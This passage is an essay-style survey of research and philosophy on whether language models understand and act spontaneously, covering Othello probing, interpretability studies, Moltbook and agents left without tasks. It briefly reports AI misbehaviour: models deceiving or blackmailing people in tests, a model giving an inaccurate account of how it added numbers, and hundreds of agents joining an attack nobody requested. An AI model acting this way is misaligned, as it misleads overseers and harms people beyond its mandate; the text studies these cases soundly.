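Whether such evidence helps depends on what the rival explanations predict. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.20 to the hypothesis that a model understands ordinary talk about gardening, and 0.80 to mimicry, meaning that it produces suitable replies without grasping them. The model then passes a conversation test. If understanding predicts a pass with probability 0.9 and mimicry predicts one with probability 0.8, Bayes' rule gives

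P(understanding | pass) = (0.20 × 0.9) / (0.20 × 0.9 + 0.80 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.82 ≈ 0.22.

The pass hardly matters, because a mimic would probably have passed too. Now suppose researchers instead find something that understanding still predicts at 0.9 but mimicry predicts at only 0.1:

P(understanding | finding) = (0.20 × 0.9) / (0.20 × 0.9 + 0.80 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69.

Understanding predicted both results equally well, so the difference comes entirely from what mimicry predicted. The numbers are invented, and people who disagree about models would choose different ones. A behavioural test could also produce a finding of the second kind, if the tester thought of a question that mimics nearly always get wrong. But some versions of the mimicry hypothesis make definite predictions about what is inside a model, which researchers can check directly.

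### A model that learned Othello from lists of moves

One such version holds that a model trained to predict sequences learns only which items tend to follow which. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, tested this with the board game Othello. Two players place discs, black on one side and white on the other, on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then flip to the player's colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of discs that may have flipped several times.

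The researchers generated 20 million games of random legal moves and trained a small network, of the same general type as GPT-2, to predict the next move. Each move was a single token that named a square. They did not give the network the rules, the colours, or any sign that the tokens referred to places on a board. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it had not memorised games, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

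They then used probes to look for the board inside the network. A probe is a separate, much smaller program that researchers train to work out some fact from a model's activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes its input. (Gurnee and Tegmark's formula for the latitude and longitude of places was a probe.) The best probe classified squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of only 1.7%. On an untrained network with random internal numbers, the same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26%, so the probe was not simply working out the position on its own.

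A probe can show that a network contains information without showing that the network uses it. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations in the middle of a game until the probe read one square as a different colour. If the network used the board, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board. They counted each legal move it missed and each illegal move it included as an error. Judged against the altered board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it. The edits worked equally well for positions that no legal game can reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have copied those predictions from games with the same positions, because no such games exist.

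Li and colleagues assumed that the network labelled discs black and white, as people do, and thought it encoded the board in a complicated, non-linear way. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that it encoded discs linearly as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. A linear probe was about 75% accurate at predicting the colours and up to 99.6% accurate at predicting the relative labels. Adding one list of numbers to the activations was then enough to flip a disc in the network's representation of the board.

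However, Nanda and colleagues also found that in the second half of a game, the network often computed the correct moves at an earlier layer than the full board. It seems to have learned shortcuts for crowded boards, where nearly every empty square is a legal move, though editing its internal representation of the board still changed its predictions. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on the game. They report that all seven learned the board layout, with up to 99% accuracy on a measure that needs no labelled examples.

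These experiments refute the claim that a network trained to predict sequences can learn only which items follow which. But Othello is a very small world, and a list of moves determines the whole position. Sentences about beans leave out most of what is true of beans, so it is much harder to recover a model of the garden from text than a model of the board from moves.

### Adding by one method and describing another

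In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues tried to follow the steps by which Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches an answer. A single artificial neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so they built a replacement model that approximates the original with about 30 million "features", which more often correspond to something a person can name. They then traced which features influenced which others, and tested the resulting diagram by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

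When the researchers gave the model the sum 36 + 59, they found two parallel processes. One estimated the answer as near 92. The other worked out the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two results gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. They found no sign that the model had used this method.

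Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to explain sums from texts in which people explain them, but it developed its own method of adding separately, through training that rewarded correct predictions. This weakens Turing's oral examination, in which the machine had to explain and defend its sonnet, because a model can give a good explanation that describes somebody else's method.

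The model's mistaken account of how it adds doesn't show that it can't add. People also give confident but mistaken accounts of their own thinking, as the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 from experiments in which people misreported the reasons for their choices. The model had memorised a small addition table, as schoolchildren do, but its adding mechanism was more general than a list of sums, because it also worked in text that didn't ask for addition. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active when the model read a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* and had to predict the year of publication. Counting from the journal's first years gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

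Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their published examples, which are successes, reveal only a small part of the mechanism. One case of a false explanation shows that such explanations occur, but not how often.

### Can a model report its own internal states?

To check whether a model's statements about itself are ever accurate, a researcher needs to know independently what is going on inside it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore recorded the pattern of activity that went with a concept, added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. A model that merely repeats what people say about their inner lives could not name the added concept, because nothing in the text mentions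 it.

Models sometimes correctly named a concept that researchers had planted inside them. Even Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best at this, succeeded only about 20% of the time. Guessing can't easily explain the successes, because there are so many possible concepts. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also found no false alarms when they planted nothing, so the models weren't simply claiming to notice something every time. Detection was strongest when the model was playing the assistant character that developers give it in later training.

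Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with large open models and found that the models could often detect an anomaly without identifying it. When the models guessed wrongly, they favoured common, concrete words such as "apple". The experiments therefore support only the narrow conclusion that some reports by some models depend on their internal states in roughly the right way. A listener who has only the report can't tell whether it is one of these.

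### Concepts that a model could put into words

A later Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), examined which internal states a model can report. It took the idea of a workspace from neuroscience. On that theory, the brain does most of its processing in specialised systems outside awareness, and we become aware of something when the brain broadcasts it to many systems at once. The researchers looked for states in language models that do a similar job.

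Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a state disposes the model to produce, now or later. It works as follows:

1. Take the activations h at some layer, and calculate how a tiny change in them would alter the activations at the last layer, at the same position and at later ones.
2. Average this over 1,000 varied prompts. The result is a matrix, J, for that layer.
3. Multiply h by J, then convert the result into a score for each token in the vocabulary, as the model does at its last layer.

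The averaging picks out states that would tend to make a model mention spiders in many contexts, rather than states that happen to produce the word in one.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced only the "spider" component with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a similar unstated step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the substitute in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

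One swap can also affect several tasks. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the capital, the language and the continent that the model gave. Across 16 tasks of this kind, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The researchers can't say whether the model handles small numbers in some other way or whether their lens fails to find them.

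Most of what happened inside the model didn't depend on these states, which account for at most a tenth of the variation in its activations. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in these states. When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Anthropic reports that when the researchers suppressed the states more generally, Claude still conversed normally but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions".

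If a model can chat normally while much of its capacity for multi-step reasoning is disabled, then normal chat is poor evidence of that capacity. This matters for short Turing tests such as Jones and Bergen's, in which most of the judges made small talk.

Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences. They acknowledge that their lens finds only concepts with a single-token name, and that language models lack the feedback loops through which the brain is thought to broadcast information. The study comes from Anthropic, which makes the models, but Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, examined it closely. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they describe several rounds of exchanges with one of the researchers while Anthropic was still revising the report, partly in response to their queries.

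### Defining a concept and applying it

The Spanish passage shows that a model can use information in one task by a route it doesn't use in another. By contrast, a student who can explain what a rhyme scheme is can normally also recognise one, so examiners need to ask only a few questions. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues argued that a few questions are enough because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of familiar ways. If models misunderstand them in other ways, they could pass the exam without having the concept. The title refers to the sham villages of the Potemkin legend, which had fronts but no houses.

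The researchers chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and asked seven models to define them. The definitions were correct 94% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to say whether something was an example of the concept, to write an example, and to edit a text so that it became or stopped being one. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't.

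After giving a correct definition, the models failed at a rate of 0.55 when classifying, 0.40 when writing and 0.40 when editing. The researchers scaled the classification rate so that 1 equals random guessing, which is wrong half the time. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models were wrong in about 27% of cases, not 55%. That is poor for a model that has just given the definition, but far better than chance.

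The comparison with people is less secure. The study assumes that a person who gives a correct definition has the concept, but its main rates come from models alone and can't confirm this. Students do recite definitions they can't apply, which is why teachers also set exercises. Sometimes failing to apply a concept is also compatible with partly grasping it, since someone who spots irony in three stories out of four has some idea of what irony is.

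The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and it is unclear how models released in 2026 would score on the original tasks. A separate experiment in the study gives one hint. The researchers asked each model to produce an example of a concept and later asked it whether that example fit the concept. GPT-4o often contradicted itself, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 1 again means guessing. OpenAI's o3-mini, which was trained to reason step by step before it answers, scored only 0.03. Most leading models now reason this way, so they probably contradict themselves less, though they could still be consistently wrong.

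Mancoridis and colleagues learned something about how models handle concepts without looking inside them. They chose tasks that a person with the concept would find about equally easy, and observed where the models' performance differed between tasks.

### The parallel with behaviourism

That example is awkward for Konigsberg (2026), who argues in *Beyond Behavior* that people who evaluate AI are repeating a mistake psychologists made in the first half of the twentieth century. In 1913 John Watson declared that psychology should be an objective science of behaviour. For nearly fifty years, many psychologists treated beliefs and reasoning as beyond the reach of science, which left them unable to explain much of what people do. In the late 1950s the cognitive revolution made inner processes a respectable subject again.

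Konigsberg thinks Turing made a similar commitment for AI. Developers test what a system outputs, then say that it "reasons" or "understands", which are claims about how it produced the output. He holds that better benchmarks can't fix this, since a system that works out an answer and one that looks it up can produce the same answer. He borrows the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry out that procedure, of which benchmarks test only the first.

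Konigsberg is right that a score does not reveal a procedure. When a model added 36 and 59, neither its correct answer nor its explanation revealed how it had done so. But the history of psychology supports a milder conclusion than his. After the cognitive revolution, psychologists still studied behaviour, and inferred inner processes from how long people took and what mistakes they made. Konigsberg himself calls behaviour indispensable, but he also says that no behavioural test can distinguish reasoning from a lookup table, which is true only if the table can be arbitrarily large. He also claims that the field has no way to ask about inner processes, although Li and colleagues had already done so in 2022 with a model trained on Othello moves.

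### Is "real understanding" an idle posit?

In *The Mimicry Trap*, the biologist Gilestro makes nearly the opposite complaint. He thinks that sceptics, rather than benchmark designers, refuse to learn from evidence. They concede that a system performs well, call the performance mimicry and never say what would change their minds. His historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved poet in Boston. In 1772 eighteen prominent citizens questioned her and attested that she had written her poems. Thomas Jefferson still denied that she was a poet, without saying what she would have had to write to count as one. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the sceptics' reasoning with Jefferson's.

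He expresses the objection in terms of probability. Let B be the evidence from behaviour, M the evidence from mechanism and E the "essence" that a sceptic says is missing. If E has no consequences for either, then

P(B, M | E) = P(B, M | not E),

and no observation can bear on whether E is present. Gilestro concludes that E does no work except to protect a verdict the sceptic had already reached, so we should drop it. He does not object to unobservable things as such. Nobody has seen an electron with the naked eye, but electrons make a difference to what we observe. A sceptic can escape the objection by stating in advance a test that could actually be run, and that would also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal.

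This is a fair demand of anyone who claims the evidence shows that understanding is absent. Searle doesn't meet it, because he never identified the property of brains that produces intrinsic intentionality. But if the evidence is equally likely with and without E, it also can't show that a model has E. Dropping E may make our theories simpler, but that doesn't show that nothing is missing.

Each of us also knows understanding from experience, so someone who posits it isn't inventing an extra cause to protect a verdict. Gilestro could accept this, since he sets experience aside and defines intelligence as the flexible pursuit of goals in varied and new environments. He allows that someone may grant models that kind of intelligence and still deny that they understand. His argument is therefore strongest against people who deny that models are intelligent no matter what the models do, and much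 weaker against people who doubt only that models understand.

Gilestro and Konigsberg both want evidence about mechanism to count alongside behaviour. Gilestro says Turing's indifference to mechanism was a useful corrective in 1950 but is now a drawback. They disagree about who has the burden of proof. Konigsberg says that those who credit models with reasoning haven't justified the claim. Gilestro says that inspecting the models could have revealed lookup tables but hasn't, so those who flatly deny that models reason need an argument too.

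### Block's machine and Searle's room

Gilestro's point about lookup tables is the clearest case in which internal evidence settles a question. Block's machine, which finds every reply in a stored list of conversations, has no part that stands for France. Its replies about the capital, the language and the continent are stored separately, so changing all three would mean finding and rewriting each one. In Claude, a single swap of the part that stands for France often changed all three. The Othello network likewise adjusted its moves to positions that no legal game could have produced. The same experiments would not give such results on Block's machine unless somebody had rigged the table to respond to the tampering.

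That does not affect Block's own argument, which requires only that such a machine be possible. The experiments also provide some of what functionalists require, because a state that affects many different answers in the appropriate way plays part of the role that a belief about France plays in a person.

Searle's objection survives because it covers any program, including one with a state for France. The Bayesian example leaves out the possibility that a system has all the right internal structure and understands nothing, because it treats mimicry as a single hypothesis. Suppose we divide the 0.80 into 0.60 for crude mimicry, which relies on stored phrases and surface patterns, and 0.20 for structured mimicry, which has the same internal organisation as understanding but grasps nothing. Researchers then find the organisation. Understanding and structured mimicry both predicted this at 0.9,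 and crude mimicry at 0.1:

| Hypothesis | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Structured mimicry | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Crude mimicry | 0.60 | 0.14 |

Understanding has become more than twice as probable, but only because crude mimicry has become less probable. Further findings of the same kind could almost eliminate crude mimicry, but understanding would never rise above 0.5, because each finding supports structured mimicry just as much as it supports understanding. A functionalist would reject the table because she thinks a system with all of the right organisation does understand, so structured mimicry is not a separate possibility. Searle would reject it for the opposite reason, because he gave zero probability to the idea that a program suffices for understanding.

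The man in the Chinese room could even carry out the swap himself. He would replace one column of numbers with another and hand back the characters for Beijing instead of Paris, without knowing that he had switched the country from France to China.

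## Whether language models and agents act spontaneously, 2023–2026

A model could understand everything it wrote, but its thoughts would still lack spontaneity if it only ever reacted to what people gave it. A recent argument that language models lack spontaneity builds on Chomsky's account of how people use language, which began as an attack on behaviourism.

### Producing sentences and using them

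Skinner's *Verbal Behavior* (1957) explained speech as responses controlled by stimuli. On his account, someone who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to some subtle property of the picture. In a 1959 review, Chomsky replied that the same person might have said that the picture clashed with the wallpaper or hung too low, or mentioned last summer's camping trip. Skinner could name a controlling property for each remark, but only after hearing it. "We identify the stimulus when we hear the response," Chomsky wrote, so the theory could not predict what anyone would say.

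In *Cartesian Linguistics* (1966), Chomsky described the "creative aspect of language use" as a combination of three properties. Ordinary speech is unbounded, meaning there is no limit to the number of different things a speaker can say, and it is also stimulus-free and appropriate to the situation. It is easy to build something with only some of these properties. A program that strings together random sentences from a grammar is unbounded and stimulus-free, but its sentences don't fit the situation. A smoke alarm sounds at the right moment, but it isn't stimulus-free, because smoke completely determines when it sounds.

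Being creative in this sense takes no talent, since ordinary conversation qualifies. It also differs from productivity, the power to form new combinations from given elements by rule. English lets a speaker put one clause inside another without end, so "the beans rotted" can become "she said the beans rotted" and then "he heard that she said the beans rotted". The theory of computation showed how a finite procedure can have unlimited output, and linguists used it to explain productivity, which is half of Descartes' puzzle. But no rule of grammar determines which of these sentences a speaker will use on a given occasion, or whether she will talk about something else.

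### Impelled but never inclined

Vincent Carchidi, who wrote *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’*, thinks that people who credit language models with creativity have confused it with productivity. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What people say suits their situation, but nobody can find a stimulus that fixes it without first hearing what they say.
2. A language model always produces an output when it receives an input, and never otherwise.
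3. An observer can therefore identify what controls a model's output without knowing anything more about the situation.
4. So something always impels a model to produce its output, and the model is never merely inclined to.

A model's replies suit the situation, but Carchidi calls this merely functional appropriateness. Developers reshaped successive models until the outputs served people's purposes. OpenAI described GPT-2 as far from usable in 2019, and in 2023 it reported that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam. Carchidi thinks the later model works better, as a sharper saw does, but relates to its input in the same way. He applies this even to an OpenAI model that in 2026 disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He adds that the model would be no freer if it knew the disproof was correct. His conclusion therefore concerns only spontaneity, and someone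 could accept it while believing that models understand what they write.

Carchidi extends the argument to agents, which can take many steps after a single instruction. He cites a catalogue of 18 agent designs and finds that in every one the agent serves identifiable human goals, even when it infers what the user is likely to want next. He also considers starting an agent with a random input instead of a human request, but argues that doing things for no reason doesn't make a machine creative. It would also have to use language in ways that other people found appropriate, and not just because they were treating the machine as an extension of themselves. This reply is fair, and it agrees with Turing's view that a random element does not solve the main problem.

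### Does the input fix the output?

The weak point is the step from the second premise to the third. A model's output, y, depends on three things:

y = f(x, θ, r),

where x is the whole input, θ the model's parameters and r the random numbers that pick each token. Carchidi is right that without x there is no y. It doesn't follow that x fixes y. Suppose someone types "Write about anything you like" into two different models. One might write about lighthouses and the other about a quarrel between sisters. An observer who knows only the input can predict that text will appear, but not what it will be about, which is the position Skinner was in with the painting.

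Carchidi's contrast seems sharp because he compares *whether* a model produces something with *what* a person says. Models and people look more alike if we ask the same question about both. We can easily predict whether the neighbour will respond to "Good morning", just as we can predict whether a model will respond. It is harder to predict what she will say next, or how a model will answer an open invitation.

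He could reply that anyone with the parameters and the random numbers can calculate the model's output exactly, whereas nobody can do this for the neighbour. But that explanation relies on the model's internal state rather than on a stimulus in its surroundings, and people who think human speech has causes say that the speaker's brain plays the same role. Carchidi objects that nobody has explained how such causes would make speech fit its context. He also argues that an explanation in terms of what brain states mean would describe a person's use of language without explaining it.

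These objections show that we have a complete causal account of the model's output and none of the neighbour's. This large difference in our knowledge reflects a difference between the model and the neighbour themselves only if no such account of her exists, and Carchidi concedes that scientists might find one. He also reports that Chomsky uses "stimulus-free" to mean uncaused, but Chomsky's observations about the painting support only the weaker claim that nobody can identify a trigger.

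It is more plausible that a model can't start by itself, since it computes nothing between requests. But people constantly receive input too, such as light, noise, hunger and back pain, so nobody has ever observed whether a person would speak without any. If spontaneity required producing something without input, we couldn't show that people have it.

Brains and language models still differ in two ways. A brain stays active when it receives little input, as in dreams. A person can also ignore a question, whereas a model must produce at least one token, even if that token only ends its reply. A programmer can remove most of the first difference by feeding each output back in as the next input, so the model keeps running without anyone writing to it. The second difference is smaller than it seems because a program can let an agent choose to do nothing and wait.

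Many agents run on a timer. A timer that runs a model every four hours determines when the model writes, but the content depends on the model's parameters and whatever else is in its input. Similarly, if an alarm clock wakes a neighbour at six and she writes to her sister about their grandmother, the alarm explains why she was awake to write, but not why she chose that subject. A timer therefore answers the objection that somebody must always write to the model first. It does not make the model self-determining, just as Kant's turnspit is not self-determining although it turns by itself once wound up.

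### Whose ends are they?

Kantian philosophers care more about where a system's goals come from than about what sets it going. Carchidi cites the philosopher Reto Gubelmann, who argued in 2024 that language models cannot perform speech acts, such as warning, promising or advising, because doing something requires an intention. Suppose a hunter asks a model how to find deer and its advice is useless. If a person had given that advice, we could ask whether he had made a mistake or was trying to protect the deer. Gubelmann thinks the second possibility makes no sense for a model that has not set itself the goal of protecting deer, and that such a model can only be working or broken.

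He bases this on Kant's distinction between mechanisms and organisms. A watch shows the time because a watchmaker wanted it to, whereas even a single cell repairs and maintains itself without anyone having assigned it that task. Gubelmann admits that language models don't fit neatly on the mechanical side, because during training parts of a network come to perform functions that no engineer assigned, such as working out what a pronoun refers to. But the overall goal of the training still comes from outside the network.

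The deer test is useful because it describes evidence someone could look for. A model's recorded reasoning might include a plan to mislead the hunter for the sake of the deer, and changing that reasoning might change the advice. Calling the advice a malfunction would then leave out the best explanation of it. Carchidi rejects this reading of tests in which models deceive or blackmail people. He says that researchers are calling a malfunctioning system misaligned, and that its behaviour is a function of the test they set up. He again infers that because a system needs an input, the input fixes its output. Gubelmann's better reply is that the goal of protecting deer would have come from the training, not from the model.

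But human goals also have outside origins. The neighbour wants to eat because evolution favoured creatures that did, and she likes growing beans because her grandmother taught her. If a goal with an outside origin can't be one's own, she has no goals of her own either. Gubelmann can answer that survival is built into what an organism is, since it stops being one when it stops maintaining itself. That answer covers staying alive but not growing beans. It also overstates the importance of self-maintenance. An engineer could write a simple program that guards its own files and restarts after a crash, and nobody would think that it had begun to give advice.

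In a 2026 essay in Aeon, Peter Wolfendale offers a Kantian account of autonomy that does not depend on where goals start. Decision theory describes agents that work out how to achieve fixed goals, but people also ask which goals to have, and Wolfendale calls this capacity autonomy. He describes two ways to lack it. If nothing in our biology or society influenced us, we would have no reasons to choose one thing over another, and our freedom would be arbitrary. Our freedom would be accidental if a single goal such as pleasure or survival governed all the others, because nature or upbringing would have fixed that goal. He thinks a free person has many projects, preferences and principles, and revises them when they conflict.

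On this account, the neighbour's love of gardening can come entirely from her grandmother and still be hers, because she could give it up and explain why. She might do so, for example, because it was ruining her back and she had promised to look after her grandchildren. Wolfendale sees no reason why engineers could not build something that does this. He distinguishes autonomy from wisdom (skill in using one's abilities) and from creativity (inventing new rules). He expects machines to acquire both wisdom and creativity but thinks neither would make them autonomous. He gives no design for an autonomous machine.

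Kant would object that the past still determines the outcome of the revision, but that applies to the neighbour as much as to a machine. A more practical difficulty is telling whether a model revised a goal for a reason or was merely pushed out of it. A jailbreak can make a model drop an instruction, but a string of nonsense may work as well as an argument. Wolfendale also points out that developers separate a model's training from its use, so it doesn't keep learning as people do. If it revises a goal in one conversation, the change is therefore lost afterwards unless a file preserves it.

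This suggests that an autonomous agent would give up a goal for a good reason but not for a bad one, and would later act on the change when nobody was asking about it. Observers could check this from outside, but they would need to follow the agent for much longer than a Turing test lasts.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents laid out like Reddit, opened in late January 2026. Within days the agents were debating whether they were conscious and had founded a religion, Crustafarianism, that revered crustaceans. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) classifies 31% of the posts it covers as discussions of the agents' own sentience, autonomy and existence, and treats them as philosophical introspection.

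The way the site worked makes that reading doubtful. An owner sets up each agent with text files, which *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains specify the agent's beliefs, personality and rules for posting, though some owners leave it much more freedom than others. A timer called the "heartbeat" prompts the agent to visit the site, usually every four hours or more. The site also supplied a file of suggestions, including one to start a discussion about life as an AI. An agent that posts about its own existence may therefore be following a suggestion, though few posts followed the file closely.

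In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to measure how much people were directing the agents. Li reasoned that an agent left to its timer would post at regular intervals, whereas an owner who stepped in would disturb the rhythm. The measure is

CoV = (standard deviation of the gaps between posts) / (average gap).

Li classified agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were in between. Li traced six themes that had attracted wide attention, including the religion and the claims of consciousness, and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous agent.

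These figures are much less reliable than they look. At each heartbeat, an agent reads what is new and decides whether to post. Suppose an agent posts at five successive heartbeats, four hours apart, then finds nothing worth adding until 44 hours later. The gaps between its six posts are 4, 4, 4, 4 and 44 hours, with a mean of 12 hours and a standard deviation of 16, so the CoV is 1.33. Li's method would count this agent as human-influenced although no human had intervened. Conversely, if an owner wrote "preach Crustafarianism" in the agent's file and then let it run on its timer, the method would count it as autonomous.

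Li had no sample of posts whose true origin was known, and the method leaves out 82% of the agents because they posted too rarely. To confirm the classification, Li relies mainly on a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. But Li writes in one place that the human-influenced agents came back first and in another that the timer-driven ones did, so the shutdown can't confirm the classification. There is good evidence that people could interfere, since a security flaw let anyone post as any agent. Nobody has reliably measured what share of the posts people directed.

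A later study of Moltbook bears on whether the agents' talk is unbounded. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) collected 13.5 million posts and comments from nearly five months and analysed the 30,076 agents that posted regularly enough. They converted each text into a vector and measured how much an agent's texts from the same week differed in meaning. On this scale, identical texts score 0, and two unrelated posts by different Reddit users score about 0.89. Among accounts followed for eight weeks, the agents averaged 0.49 and the Reddit users 0.79. The agents' score also fell by about 0.013 a week during their first four weeks, while the Reddit users' score did not.

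Some agents stayed varied, so the researchers interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53. In the survey, 69% of the owners of more varied agents said they judged their agent by its originality, compared with 39% of the others. The owners of more varied agents did not change their agents' settings significantly more often than the others did. In the interviews, owners of varied agents said they supplied broad or unusual material and revised it when the output became repetitive. One had discussed books with his agent at length.

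Lai and colleagues chose agents by how novel their output was and did not assign owners to treat them differently, so they can't say whether the owners' efforts caused the variety. Their measure also responds to topic and style, and Reddit users move between forums on very different subjects. Still, the narrowing is a reason to doubt that these agents use language as freely as people do. The agents could form endless new sentences, but they used less of that range over time. A person who read only one website for five months might become repetitive too, but she would probably get bored and look for something else.

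Moltbook is therefore relevant to whether agents speak without a trigger, but most of what made it famous is poor evidence that they do. Better evidence would be a remark that fitted the discussion but could not be traced to the agent's files, its owner's messages or what it had just read. Checking this would require a complete record of all three, which the public posts do not include.

### Agents without a task

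Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, had much better records. He ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI three times each, with ten cycles per run. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a private note that became part of its input for the next. It could also store memories and send messages to a human operator, who normally wrote only in reply. Its instructions stated that it had no external task and included the words "can do what you want".

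In all 18 runs the agents found something to do, rather than producing random text or stopping. In seven runs they set themselves a project. One agent, using OpenAI's o3, began by reviewing what it already knew about ant colonies. It then proposed a search algorithm in which simulated ants leave a chemical warning on bad routes, wrote code for it and found four mistakes in the code without being able to run it. In four runs the agents experimented on themselves. One that used Google's Gemini predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by reading its own notes. In the remaining seven runs the agents philosophised about their own nature. An agent using Claude Opus suggested that "we feel free because we're too complex to predict ourselves", which is close to Lloyd's explanation of why people feel free.

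The agent's behaviour was largely predictable from the model it used. All six runs with GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three with Opus produced philosophy, but xAI's Grok did something different each time. Szeider thinks the models' training explains these tendencies better than self-awareness does.

The experiment counts against Carchidi's claim that the input controls what a model does. Every agent started from the same instructions, yet they arrived at subjects as different as ant algorithms and the paradox of the Ship of Theseus. The differences must have come from the models, from chance or from the operator's replies. Some models were consistent across runs, so chance probably doesn't explain all the differences. Earlier events caused whatever the models contributed, so in Kantian terms this looks like relative spontaneity.

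The agents had less freedom than "do what you want" suggests, however. The same instructions described them as "designed for continuous exploration" and stated that they existed in cycles and must choose what to explore. An agent that explores its own existence in cycles is doing more or less what this wording encourages. Szeider did not try other wordings, so the effect of this one is unknown. The operator also sometimes steered the agents. When the Opus agent claimed a connection with Gödel's theorems, the operator challenged it. The agent replied that it had preferred an attractive link to a rigorous one, and turned to scientific theories instead.

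That episode comes closest to self-determination by reasons, because the agent changed its method in response to a criticism. But it kept the same subject, and it might have given way just as readily to a bad objection, as language models often do. A better experiment would let agents settle on projects over hundreds of cycles, then give some a good reason to stop and others a poor one. If the agents stopped mostly for the good reasons, and later chose different projects because of them, they would be doing much of what Wolfendale asks for. It would not matter that their first interests came from training, since the neighbour's first interests came from her grandmother.

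### Acting together without a request

In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents had joined in an attack that nobody had asked them to make. The absence of a request shows that the agents went beyond their instructions, but not that they acted spontaneously. If a woman asks her nephew to get rid of the slugs in her garden, and he and his friends climb the fence at night to poison the ones next door without being told to, they have chosen the means themselves but are still pursuing her goal.

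An unrequested action is therefore weak evidence of autonomy in Wolfendale's sense, which concerns goals, unless investigators can show that the agents were no longer serving an assigned goal. The number of agents does not matter, since a thousand agents can all pursue a goal they were given. A single agent that refused to continue and could explain what was wrong with the goal would be better evidence.

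## Whether general intelligence requires genuine understanding

An agent that only ever pursued other people's goals might still do nearly everything a person can do with words, numbers and plans. Whether it would be generally intelligent is a further question, and people who answer it often run together three claims about understanding:

- The definitional claim is that nothing counts as generally intelligent unless it understands, however well it performs.
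- The prediction of failure is that a system without understanding is bound to do worse than people at some tasks.
- The possibility claim is that a system without understanding could do as well as people at all of them.

The prediction and the possibility claim can't both be true. The definitional claim is compatible with either, because it concerns what to call a system, not what it can do. Someone might think engineers could build a machine that does the work of a lawyer, a physicist and a gardener without understanding any of it, and still refuse to call it generally intelligent. The machine's exam results would give that person no reason to change their mind.

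### Searle, Dreyfus and what machines will fail at

Searle's Chinese room gives no reason to expect machines to perform badly, though people sometimes cite it as one. The man in the room gives answers as good as a native speaker's, and the example depends on this, because otherwise it would not separate behaviour from understanding. How well a chatbot performs is therefore not evidence for or against Searle's argument. Nor does the argument show that a machine could perform this well without understanding, because Searle assumed a perfect rulebook and didn't show that anyone could write one.

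The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus predicted that programs built on explicit rules would fail to achieve general intelligence. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he gave the example of someone betting on a horse, who usually looks at its age, past races and jockey. On a given day, though, it may matter more that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. Almost any fact could matter in some circumstances, so no list of relevant facts is complete. A programmer could add a rule for deciding which facts matter today, but would then need another rule for when to apply that one, and so on without end.

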